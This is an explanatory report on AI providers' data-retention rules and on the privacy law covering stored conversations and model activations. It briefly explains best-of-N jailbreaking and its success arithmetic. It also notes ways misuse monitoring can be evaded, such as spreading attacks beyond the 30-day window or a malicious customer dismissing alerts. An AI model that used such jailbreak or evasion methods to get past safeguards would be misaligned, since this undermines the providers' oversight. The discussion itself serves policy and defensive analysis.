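Ordinary encryption protects a stored archive from thieves, and investigators can still read all of it as long as the key survives. It does not protect customers from an operator who holds the key. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, could in theory let an operator run a probe without seeing the activations. Dong and colleagues judge current versions too slow for deployment and recommend protected hardware, which isolates the data while the model runs.

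Deletion is the only measure here that works against every later attack, as long as it includes backups and copies made for training. But if an incident is discovered after the deletion deadline, nobody can apply a new probe to it unless the operator can still replay the text. Operators should therefore usually delete activations before the transcript, since deleting only the transcript leaves the conversation recoverable.

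### Which records to treat like the conversation

Logs that store a vector for every token, from any layer, should have the same access limits and deletion date as the transcript, as should key-value caches and compressed copies. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to both. Their evidence supports this where the person holding the hidden states also has the model, as the operator always does. It does not establish how the law classifies such records.

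The same treatment is sensible for single vectors, averages over one conversation and token-by-token scores, even though there is less evidence about them. The operator chose to keep them and can best test whether they can be inverted, so the operator should have to show that they are safe. Averages over thousands of users reveal much less and can reasonably have looser rules.

A single score or written description may contain little or none of the conversation, but it is a claim about a person and may be false. The operator should record which probe or describer produced it and how often that tool is wrong, and should give the person a way to dispute it. People can correct a wrong age in an account profile only if they know it is there.

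## Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 rules on keeping customers' conversations

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on whether they must hold business customers' conversations to catch misuse of their strongest models. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention, even for customers used to zero data retention (ZDR). In August, OpenAI previewed a system that searches for misuse while the customer controls the stored text, and Anthropic announced a similar one two weeks later. These rules cover text and safety alerts, and the companies' pages describing them don't mention internal activations.

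### Anthropic's 30-day requirement

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, requires prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers "covered models". Anthropic uses this term for models whose abilities would make misuse more dangerous. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. By 9 November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six, including Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

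Buying Claude through another company doesn't exempt a customer from the requirement, but it can change who holds the data. Conversations through Amazon Bedrock stay with Amazon, and those through Google's Agent Platform stay with Google. Customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) can still use older Claude models.

Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

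1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A filter that checks each request separately and stores nothing treats the 300th attempt the same as the first. Anthropic also mentions state espionage and data extortion, where the pattern appears only across many requests.

This is a good argument for keeping some record across requests, but detecting best-of-N attacks wouldn't by itself require keeping the text. An operator could store one safety score per request and look for accounts with unusually many high scores. The operator would need the text to check whether a score was right, or to connect requests that would each score low and are linked only by their subject matter.

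Anthropic hasn't explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that detection needs 30 days specifically. An attacker who knows the limit could spread an operation over several months.

### Access, use and exceptions to deletion

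By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. Anthropic records each access in a log that it calls tamper-proof and that reviewers can't change or suppress. Because Anthropic runs the log, customers have to trust the company's account of it. Eligible customers can get their own log of Anthropic's access and have their data encrypted with a key they hold. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, customers who hold their own key can audit its use and remove Anthropic's access.

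Anthropic also promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. Read literally, this promise allows Anthropic to train a safety classifier, such as an activation probe, on the data.

Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Covered Models* describes 30 days as a minimum and makes an exception for safety investigations. Neither page sets a maximum for these cases. Anthropic does name the reasons for longer storage, so another user in lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, went too far in concluding from its promise of deletion in "almost all cases" that it could keep data for as long as it liked. But most flagged conversations are probably harmless, so the exception for flagged data may mainly affect customers who did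 nothing wrong.

### Customers' objections

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also expected risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

Three large companies restricted their use of Anthropic's models, according to Global Security Mag. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed for an irrevocable ZDR guarantee before offering Anthropic's latest model through its own products. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. The consulting firm Booz Allen barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work involving proprietary software. The article doesn't give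 the companies' reasons, so it is unclear how much they were responding to the 30-day rule rather than being generally cautious about outside suppliers.

Regulated businesses gave Anthropic more specific reasons, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that adds another supplier to store sensitive data has to notify its customers and update its contracts. Many of these businesses also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to read these documents, so the businesses wanted them to review any flagged conversation.

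Security specialists disagreed about the rule. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that logging is a fundamental part of security and that companies already keep logs of email and databases. He advised anyone who can't accept 30-day retention to run an open-weight model on their own machines. His comparison with email is imperfect because a company can usually decide how long to keep its email logs, whereas Anthropic set the retention period for these conversations.

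Donald McFarlane, a board member at the security company Xcape, argued that storing someone's data should create duties like those of a bailment. A bailment is a legal relationship in which one party holds another's property for an agreed purpose, as a cloakroom holds a coat. He added that thousands of dull interactions can together reveal something very sensitive. Anthropic's case for retention relies on the same fact, because it hopes to find attackers by combining requests.

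### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing for business customers with ZDR. Its existing ZDR-compatible safety checks examine each interaction separately, while the new system compares related interactions. OpenAI describes the process roughly as follows.

1. The customer's prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
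2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across interactions.
3. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and decides whether to act against the account.
4. The customer investigates with its own records. It can choose to share text with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access and what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for a cyberattack. Counting high scores might miss this, because neither conversation would necessarily score high.

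The system therefore has to retain some information about the first conversation when it examines the second. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He considers the design feasible because security teams have long worked with derived indicators, but thinks verification is the hard part. Сизов writes in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (2026) that a monitoring agent captures interactions once triggered and then analyses them across sessions. This would be a form of selective logging, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify what triggers the capture or whether the system also stores summaries or scores.

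OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but searches in late November found no public copy. The closest substitute is the abstract of *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team. Tetali proposes combining encryption, remote attestation and confidential computing (processing data in hardware that isolates it from the machine's operator). He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. The abstract describes an area of research and doesn't establish how the product works.

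Outsiders therefore can't yet check OpenAI's central promise, that it finds patterns across conversations while none of its staff can read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* made this criticism in August. Software that searches encrypted text normally has to decrypt it on some machine, and the strength of the promise depends on who controls that machine. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes both companies' systems as a shift from promising not to look at data to being unable to look. This describes their aim fairly, but the public evidence is still mostly promises.

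The one stated exception is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review them, even for customers with ZDR. US law requires the company to report such material. The August announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI's Safety Retention provision, which lets staff read some flagged content, fits with a system in which staff never see flagged content.

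OpenAI began the rollout in September, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*. In late November the company was also testing Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts from OpenAI even while a model processes them.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on Fable models for their own internal applications, and reserved the right to withdraw it. Weeks earlier, it had called 30-day retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks. It presumably judged the risk from selected customers acceptable for a few months.

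Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that a public beta opened on 23 November. Prompts and outputs are stored in the customer's own cloud account, and Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. The customer controls the encryption keys, access policies and audit logs. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the 30-day period still applies. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. EFS therefore changes who keeps the conversations but does not remove the obligation to keep them.

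When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the type of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives an alert and some monitoring metadata, but can't open the transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic promises not to train models or classifiers on the data. This promise is stricter than the one for the ordinary 30-day archive.

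| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI in a planned option | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, as an option for some | The customer | The customer |
| What the AI company receives | The text, or access to it under set conditions | Category and severity of an alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
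| Who reviews flagged text | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer | The customer |
| Status in late November | In force | Rollout since September | Public beta |

Both newer systems reduce the number of outsiders who may read a harmless conversation after a false alarm. They also give the customer more work, since it now has to provide staff to review the alerts. Gogia says that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

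A more serious weakness is that the customer itself may be misusing the model. Criminals who set up a company for this purpose can dismiss every alert as a false alarm, and the AI company has no text with which to contradict them. Anthropic limits this risk by restricting EFS to eligible organisations and continuing to run its real-time classifiers. Its argument for EFS is stronger when someone has stolen an honest customer's credentials, because the customer wants to find the intruder and knows better than Anthropic what its own employees normally do.

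Accounts of the beta leave unclear how the customer's team can read flagged transcripts. Abdullahi reports that the team reviews them, while Exame reports that EFS stores its safety records in a protected format that the team can't read directly. The team presumably needs its own logs or a tool from Anthropic to match an identifier to a conversation. A customer with neither would know that something was wrong but couldn't find out what it was.

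### Who agrees to the recording

The organisation that buys access agrees first, by accepting the provider's terms. It can also sign a data processing addendum, which governs how the provider handles personal data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* offers one. Large organisations can negotiate. Anthropic's consultations on EFS included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. As Help Net Security notes, these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views don't represent the whole market.

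Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains the procedure for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) who use Claude directly. A workspace is a section of the customer's account with its own settings. An administrator or owner selects 30-day retention and accepts further terms in a dialog box. The change usually takes effect immediately for new requests and never applies to earlier ones. Other members of the workspace can see the setting but can't change it.

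Turning on retention for a workspace can affect people who never use a covered model. Suppose a law firm has an app that summarises witness statements with an older Claude model under ZDR. An administrator turns on retention in the same workspace so that developers can try Fable 5.2. ZDR then no longer applies anywhere in the workspace, and Anthropic begins to keep the witness statements too. The app keeps working with the same access keys, so the lawyers who use it may not notice the change. The firm could prevent this by creating a separate workspace for the new model.

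The lawyers might learn about the change from an office policy, if the firm has one and updates it. They can't turn retention off for their own requests, so their practical choice is to stop using the app, which may not be realistic if their employer expects them to use it. A member of the public who uses another company's product built on Claude has even less say in the decision and would depend on that company's privacy notice.

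The witness did not agree to any step in this chain. The firm might have to tell its clients about a new supplier, but that duty would not cover an opposing witness, who isn't a client. EFS would help the witness in one respect, because fewer people outside the firm could read the statement, although Anthropic's software would still scan it. EFS might also lead to fewer notices, since a firm that stores the text with its existing cloud provider may not have to announce a new supplier.

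### Consumer plans and flagged chats

The June rule didn't change consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept those conversations. ConductAtlas, which summarises the privacy policy in effect since 12 January 2026, reports that Anthropic may train models on consumers' chats unless they opt out. In October 2025, Anthropic said that if people allow training, it keeps the chats they start or resume afterwards for up to five years.

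Even when a user opts out of training, Anthropic may still analyse chats that its systems flag for safety review and use them to train models for its Safeguards team, according to its consumer guidance from the same month. Anthropic could therefore train a misuse detector on a chat that an earlier detector flagged by mistake, even though the user had opted out.

*Privacy Designed With Intelligence* states that OpenAI likewise lets people opt out of having their conversations used for training. OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and Axios reports that Private Safety Processing wasn't designed for them either. Consumers therefore get weaker protection than large businesses, but they can change the training setting themselves, whereas employees depend on an administrator.

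Anthropic generally keeps the text of conversations that violate its usage policy for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. A score can therefore remain on file for five years after the text is deleted. During that time, it may still count against the user, although nobody can check it against the text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers.

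The retention periods don't distinguish between scores computed from text and scores from an activation probe, such as the one Anthropic tested on live traffic. The seven-year limit therefore wouldn't prevent Anthropic from storing probe scores for that long, though this doesn't establish that it does.

### What counts as the customer's data

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* proposes that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should find out where the provider stores it, for how long, and for what purpose. The two companies' rules cover all three for prompts and responses, at least in outline, but don't specify whether numbers computed from a prompt are also the customer's data.

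Anthropic's rules come closest to mentioning activations in its instructions for administrators, which refer to keeping "Inputs, Outputs, and other data" from a workspace. "Other data" could include activations, but it could equally mean account details or the time of a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also lets ZDR customers use some features for which Anthropic keeps a narrow set of data for performance. For comparison, OpenAI's prompt cache consists of activations.

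The rules on text still affect activations, because Anthropic could replay a conversation it holds under the 30-day rule and apply a probe to any layer. Its limits on access to the text and use of it are therefore also the main limits on that kind of analysis. Under EFS, Anthropic's staff can't open the text to do this, though the scanning software could in principle do it for them.

The missing definition could do the most harm in deletion rules. A company could comply with a rule that mentions only prompts and responses and still keep an activation vector for each token, from which someone could recover the text. There is no evidence that either company does this. Both could rule it out by promising to delete prompts, responses and anything that could be used to reconstruct them.

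EFS customers could also roughly check for logged activations by looking at the size of their encrypted records. Exame reports that these records can include prompts, responses and the model's written reasoning. The customer can't read them but can see how large they are, because it pays for the storage. A conversation of 2,000 tokens takes up about 8 kilobytes as text. Activations from one layer of a model with a width of 8,192 would add about 33 megabytes, or 8 megabytes at 4 bits per number, which the customer would easily notice. A probe score for every token would add only 4 kilobytes, which the customer could mistake for a longer conversation.

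## European law and a US court order on what must be kept or deleted

A company that keeps activations from a European user's conversation is probably keeping personal data. If the conversation was about the user's health, EU law will usually require explicit consent. The EU's AI Act requires operators of some systems to keep logs, but it does not require those logs to contain activations. Courts can force a company to keep data it has promised to delete, as a US judge did with OpenAI in May 2025. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on stored activations, so the European analysis has to rely on rules made for other kinds of data.

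### One recorded question

Suppose a woman in Lyon can't remember whether she took her heart tablet this morning, and asks a chatbot how many would be dangerous. A probe for self-harm wrongly flags the exchange. The provider stores one layer's activations for all 200 tokens of the exchange, with the probe's score and the request's identifier. It deletes the text after 30 days but keeps the activations for a year for research.

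The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies even if the provider is American, because the provider offers its service to people in the EU. Most duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which here is the provider. If the woman had used her employer's chatbot, the employer would normally be the controller and the provider a "processor" acting on the employer's instructions. But a provider that records activations for its own research decides the purpose itself, which probably makes it a controller for that recording.

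### Whether the numbers are personal data

Personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The activations clearly relate to the woman if encoded information counts, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information can relate to someone even in a format that only machines can read. It also concluded that a model's weights may hold personal data as "mathematical objects". The EDPB was writing about weights and training data, but the argument is stronger for activations, because weights mix traces of millions of documents, while these vectors come from one person's question. Researchers have also turned such vectors back into text.

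Whether a person is identifiable depends on who holds the record. The leading case began when the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB pseudonymised some of the comments and passed them to the auditing firm Deloitte, which couldn't tell from the comments alone who had written them. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

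The Court of Justice of the EU decided the appeal, *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). It held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, since a recipient may be unable to identify the people concerned. However, the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, so it made no difference whether Deloitte could. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

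The chatbot's provider can easily identify the woman because the request's identifier leads to her account. If the provider gave the vectors to an independent laboratory without the identifiers, the vectors might be anonymous for the laboratory. The provider would still have had to tell her about such recipients when it collected her question.

Removing the identifiers may not be enough. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), proposes three criteria:

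- **No record isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the record with other data about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person.

Two hundred vectors of 8,192 numbers each will almost certainly be unique, so they fail the isolation criterion. They may also fail the linkage criterion if the provider has a separate list of accounts and request times. When data fails a criterion, the holder has to assess whether someone could use it to distinguish the woman from other people, because failing doesn't automatically make the data personal.

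The words that inversion recovers may or may not identify anyone. "How many tablets are dangerous?" could come from millions of people, but a question that mentions the user's cardiologist and village may identify that user. The provider can't tell which records identify someone without examining their contents. Under the draft guidelines, it would have to treat the whole collection as personal data unless it separated those records from the rest.

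The laboratory's promise not to invert the vectors would help only a little, because the EDPB doesn't count a ban in a contract as a legal prohibition. The laboratory's lack of skill isn't decisive either if it could hire someone to invert them. The regulators also expect AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, so they recommend periodically checking whether data is still anonymous.

A self-harm score of 0.93 attached to the woman's account is also personal data. The score is wrong, but the EDPB counts inaccurate information from statistical inference as personal data.

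### Consent or legitimate interest

The GDPR has six legal bases for using personal data. The provider's contract with the woman can justify computing the activations, since the model can't answer without them, but the contract can't easily justify keeping them for a year. No law obliges the provider to keep them. That leaves consent and legitimate interest as the realistic options.

Valid consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The woman would have to give it through an action, such as ticking an empty box, after the provider had explained that it records internal states and why. She must be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it, and the provider must be able to prove that she agreed. A sentence in the terms of service about "improving safety" would fail on several of these points. An administrator's acceptance on behalf of a whole company would also fail,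 because one business agreeing to another's terms does not give the employees' consent. Employees may also be unable to refuse freely if the employer they depend on is asking.

Consent works poorly for detecting misuse because an attacker would refuse it. Companies therefore tend to rely on legitimate interest for security. This legal basis doesn't require the user's agreement, but the provider has to pass the three-step test in the EDPB's opinion.

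1. **The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.** The regulators accept "improving threat detection in an information system" as an example. Keeping vectors because someone might find a use for them would be too speculative.
2. **The recording must be necessary.** The provider has to show that no less intrusive method would work. While it still has the text, it can replay it, which works almost as well for monitoring. It could also review the alarm within 30 days and then delete everything.
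3. **The woman's interests and rights must not outweigh the provider's interest.** This depends partly on what she could reasonably expect. Someone who has read that the company keeps "prompts and responses" for 30 days would hardly expect it to keep activations for a year.

A short retention period and strict limits on access could help the provider in the third step if they go beyond what the law already requires. The woman would also have a right to object, and the provider would then have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue.

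In this example, legitimate interest could plausibly support computing a score and briefly keeping a flagged exchange for review. It gives much weaker support to storing data for a year for research.

### How health data changes the answer

Her question reveals that she takes heart medication, so the record contains health data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't among them. The provider therefore needs both an exception and an ordinary legal basis.

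The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which requires a clear statement that covers this particular use of health data. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is unable to consent. The exceptions for scientific research and substantial public interest require a basis in EU or national law, which a company can't create. The exception for information a person has made public doesn't apply either, because the woman typed hers into a private chat.

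Article 9 would still apply if the provider stored only the score. A self-harm score is information about the woman's mental health, so it would be health data even if she hadn't mentioned an illness.

A 2023 ruling against Meta creates a particular problem for logging activations. The Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, unless an exception applies. Software could try to remove the sentence about the tablets from a text log, but activations have no single passage to remove, because information about the tablets can spread into the vectors of every later token.

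If applied strictly, this rule would require explicit consent from almost everyone, since a provider can't know in advance which conversations will mention health. The same would be true for text logs. Meta was combining people's data for advertising, and it is unclear whether judges would be as strict about a narrow security log. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping flagged records for only a few days and getting consent before using probes for medical or psychological traits. It would probably also have to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before it began recording, because it would be handling sensitive data on a large scale.

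### Later uses and the amount kept

Under purpose limitation, the provider must state its purpose when it collects the data and can't later use the data for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are connected, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist.

Using the woman's vectors to correct the self-harm probe would be close to the original purpose, but using them to train a probe that guesses users' ages or a draft model that makes the server faster would not. The GDPR has looser rules for scientific research, but product development doesn't qualify just because a company calls it research. If the provider relied on consent, it would need new consent for each new purpose.

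Data minimisation means keeping no more than the purpose requires. Keeping one layer of the woman's exchange instead of all 80 would cut the record from about 262 megabytes to 3.3 megabytes, but one layer can be enough to recover her question. Deleting the vectors from all 80 layers after a week would protect her more than keeping those from one layer for a year.

### Asking for a copy or for deletion

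The woman can ask the provider what it holds about her, why, for how long, and who has received it. She can also ask for a copy. The provider normally has a month to respond and must answer in a form she can understand.

A file with 1.6 million numbers wouldn't meet that standard by itself. To give a useful answer, the provider would tell her that a self-harm probe fired, what the score and threshold were, what it recorded and from which layer, and when it will delete the data. She could then dispute the score. The provider might refuse to hand over the vectors because they could reveal trade secrets about its model, and it might sometimes be right to refuse, but that would not justify hiding the score or the fact that it made a recording.

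A user can demand that the provider erase her activation vectors if the provider no longer needs them, if she withdraws her consent, or if she objects and the provider has no overriding reason to keep them. The provider can find the vectors as long as they carry the request's identifier. If it has removed every label, it may be unable to find them, and the GDPR doesn't require it to collect more information just to identify her again.

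A pending case about a baptismal register suggests how a court might view a company that deletes a chat but keeps its activations. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from the register, and the diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. A deleted transcript that the operator can reconstruct from its activations is much like those details, because the information is still recoverable. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court of Justice, gave her view of the case in October. She said that the man may seek erasure, and that the Church must obscure his details if the national court finds it has no compelling reason to keep them. Her opinion doesn't bind the judges.

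### When the model runs on the user's phone

If the same model ran on the woman's phone, Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive would apply before the GDPR's legal bases. This rule, best known for cookie banners, requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there, whether or not the information is personal. The only exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

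Consider what happens on the phone:

1. The provider sends the probe to the phone, which means storing information on her device.
2. The phone computes activations to answer her question. This is strictly necessary for the service she asked for.
3. The probe reads the activations and computes a score. She didn't ask for this, although the provider might argue that safety checks are part of the service.
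4. The phone uploads the score or the vectors. The provider thereby gains access to information on her device and would probably need her consent.

Legitimate interest can't replace consent under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, so uploading activations from a user's phone faces a stricter rule than recording the same activations on the provider's server. This is because the article covers information on the user's device. When the model runs on the server, the user sends her question herself, and the activations never exist on her phone.

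A connected car can also be a user's device. Tesla's patented design, in which the company sends classifiers to cars and gets images back, would therefore raise the same question in Europe, whatever the terms of the sales contract. But Article 5(3) requires consent only from the subscriber or user, not from others whom the car films, such as a cyclist.

### Proposals to change these rules

The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), which it had not done by late November. The existing rules therefore still apply.

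| Subject | Current law | Member states' position |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised data | Courts decide case by case | A new Article 25a would explain when such data is personal |
| Legitimate interest | The provider must pass all three steps | A new article would make it easier to rely on for AI |
| Sensitive data | Ten exceptions | A further exception for developing and operating AI, with safeguards |
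| Information on devices | Consent, with two narrow exceptions | More exceptions, including audience measurement and device security |
| Access requests | The company can refuse excessive ones | The company could also point to an "abusive intention" |

Supporters and critics describe the first change differently. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the text keeps the current definition of personal data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the view of noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, that member states are narrowing it. Both could be true, because a new article can change how a definition applies without changing its wording. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reads Article 25a as following *EDPS v SRB*, so the same data would be personal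 for the controller but possibly anonymous for an independent recipient. On that reading, little would change for a provider that can trace its records to accounts.

The article on AI could matter more. According to noyb, companies would benefit from a presumption that their interest in using personal data for AI outweighs people's rights. noyb campaigns against the proposal, so this may be the least favourable reading. Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent* reports that the text would allow AI training without prior consent, though people would keep their right to object.

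The proposed exception for sensitive data could help the provider in the heart-tablet case, because it covers operating an AI system as well as developing one. Whether a year-long archive of flagged activations counts as "operating" would depend on the final wording. The exception for device security would help less with a probe on her phone, because a self-harm probe doesn't protect the phone.

### The AI Act's logging duties

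The GDPR pushes companies to record less, while the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, requires a minimum record from systems it classifies as high-risk. That class includes software that decides which emergency patients a hospital should treat first, but a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about heart tablets.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, monitor it after sale, and check how it operates in use. For a triage system, a log entry might contain the time, the software version, the symptoms entered, the priority assigned, and whether a nurse overruled it.

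The Act sets more specific logging requirements for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, but these do not include internal states. The systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the provider, the company that builds the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital. Another law can require a different period in either case, and the Act mentions data protection law in particular.

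A triage company could log a probe's score as an event, which would make sense if the probe were its main way of detecting dangerous errors. Logging raw activations would be hard to justify as necessary for compliance. If the company stored them in the same log, it might have to keep them for six months, so it would do better to store them separately and delete them sooner.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved a delay in June, and the change is now in force. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery or toys.

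### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's output logs for copied passages. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al.*, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a large share of the logs from the Free, Plus and Pro versions since the lawsuit began.

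At a hearing in January 2025, the court refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. It asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted, according to Law360, a legal news service. On 13 May, however, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had deleted themselves (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

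OpenAI (2025) asked her the next day to reconsider, because the order forced it to disregard its legal and contractual commitments to users. Wang refused. At a hearing on 27 May she stressed that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). She also clarified the order's scope, and OpenAI told customers that it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or developers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. Consumers on free or paid plans had no exemption.

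OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), OpenAI called the order a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users worldwide. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Even if a few people did this, it is a weak reason to keep everyone else's deleted chats.

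The two sides later agreed to end the continuing duty, and Wang approved their agreement in October in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI could return to its normal deletion rules for chats from 26 September 2025 onwards. It still had to keep what it had already saved and preserve new data from accounts that the publishers identified.

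By then the dispute was over how many chats the publishers could see. They had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of those details and the court's confidentiality rules gave users enough protection.

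The sample predates the preservation order, so OpenAI already had these chats. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding on the publishers' request to penalise OpenAI.

Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) warns that other companies could face similarly broad demands. The GDPR might not protect European users from such a demand, because it lets companies refuse to erase data they need for legal claims. Its separate exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member state law. A company that received both a European deletion request and an American order to keep the data could therefore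 break one law by obeying the other, unless the legal claims exception applied.

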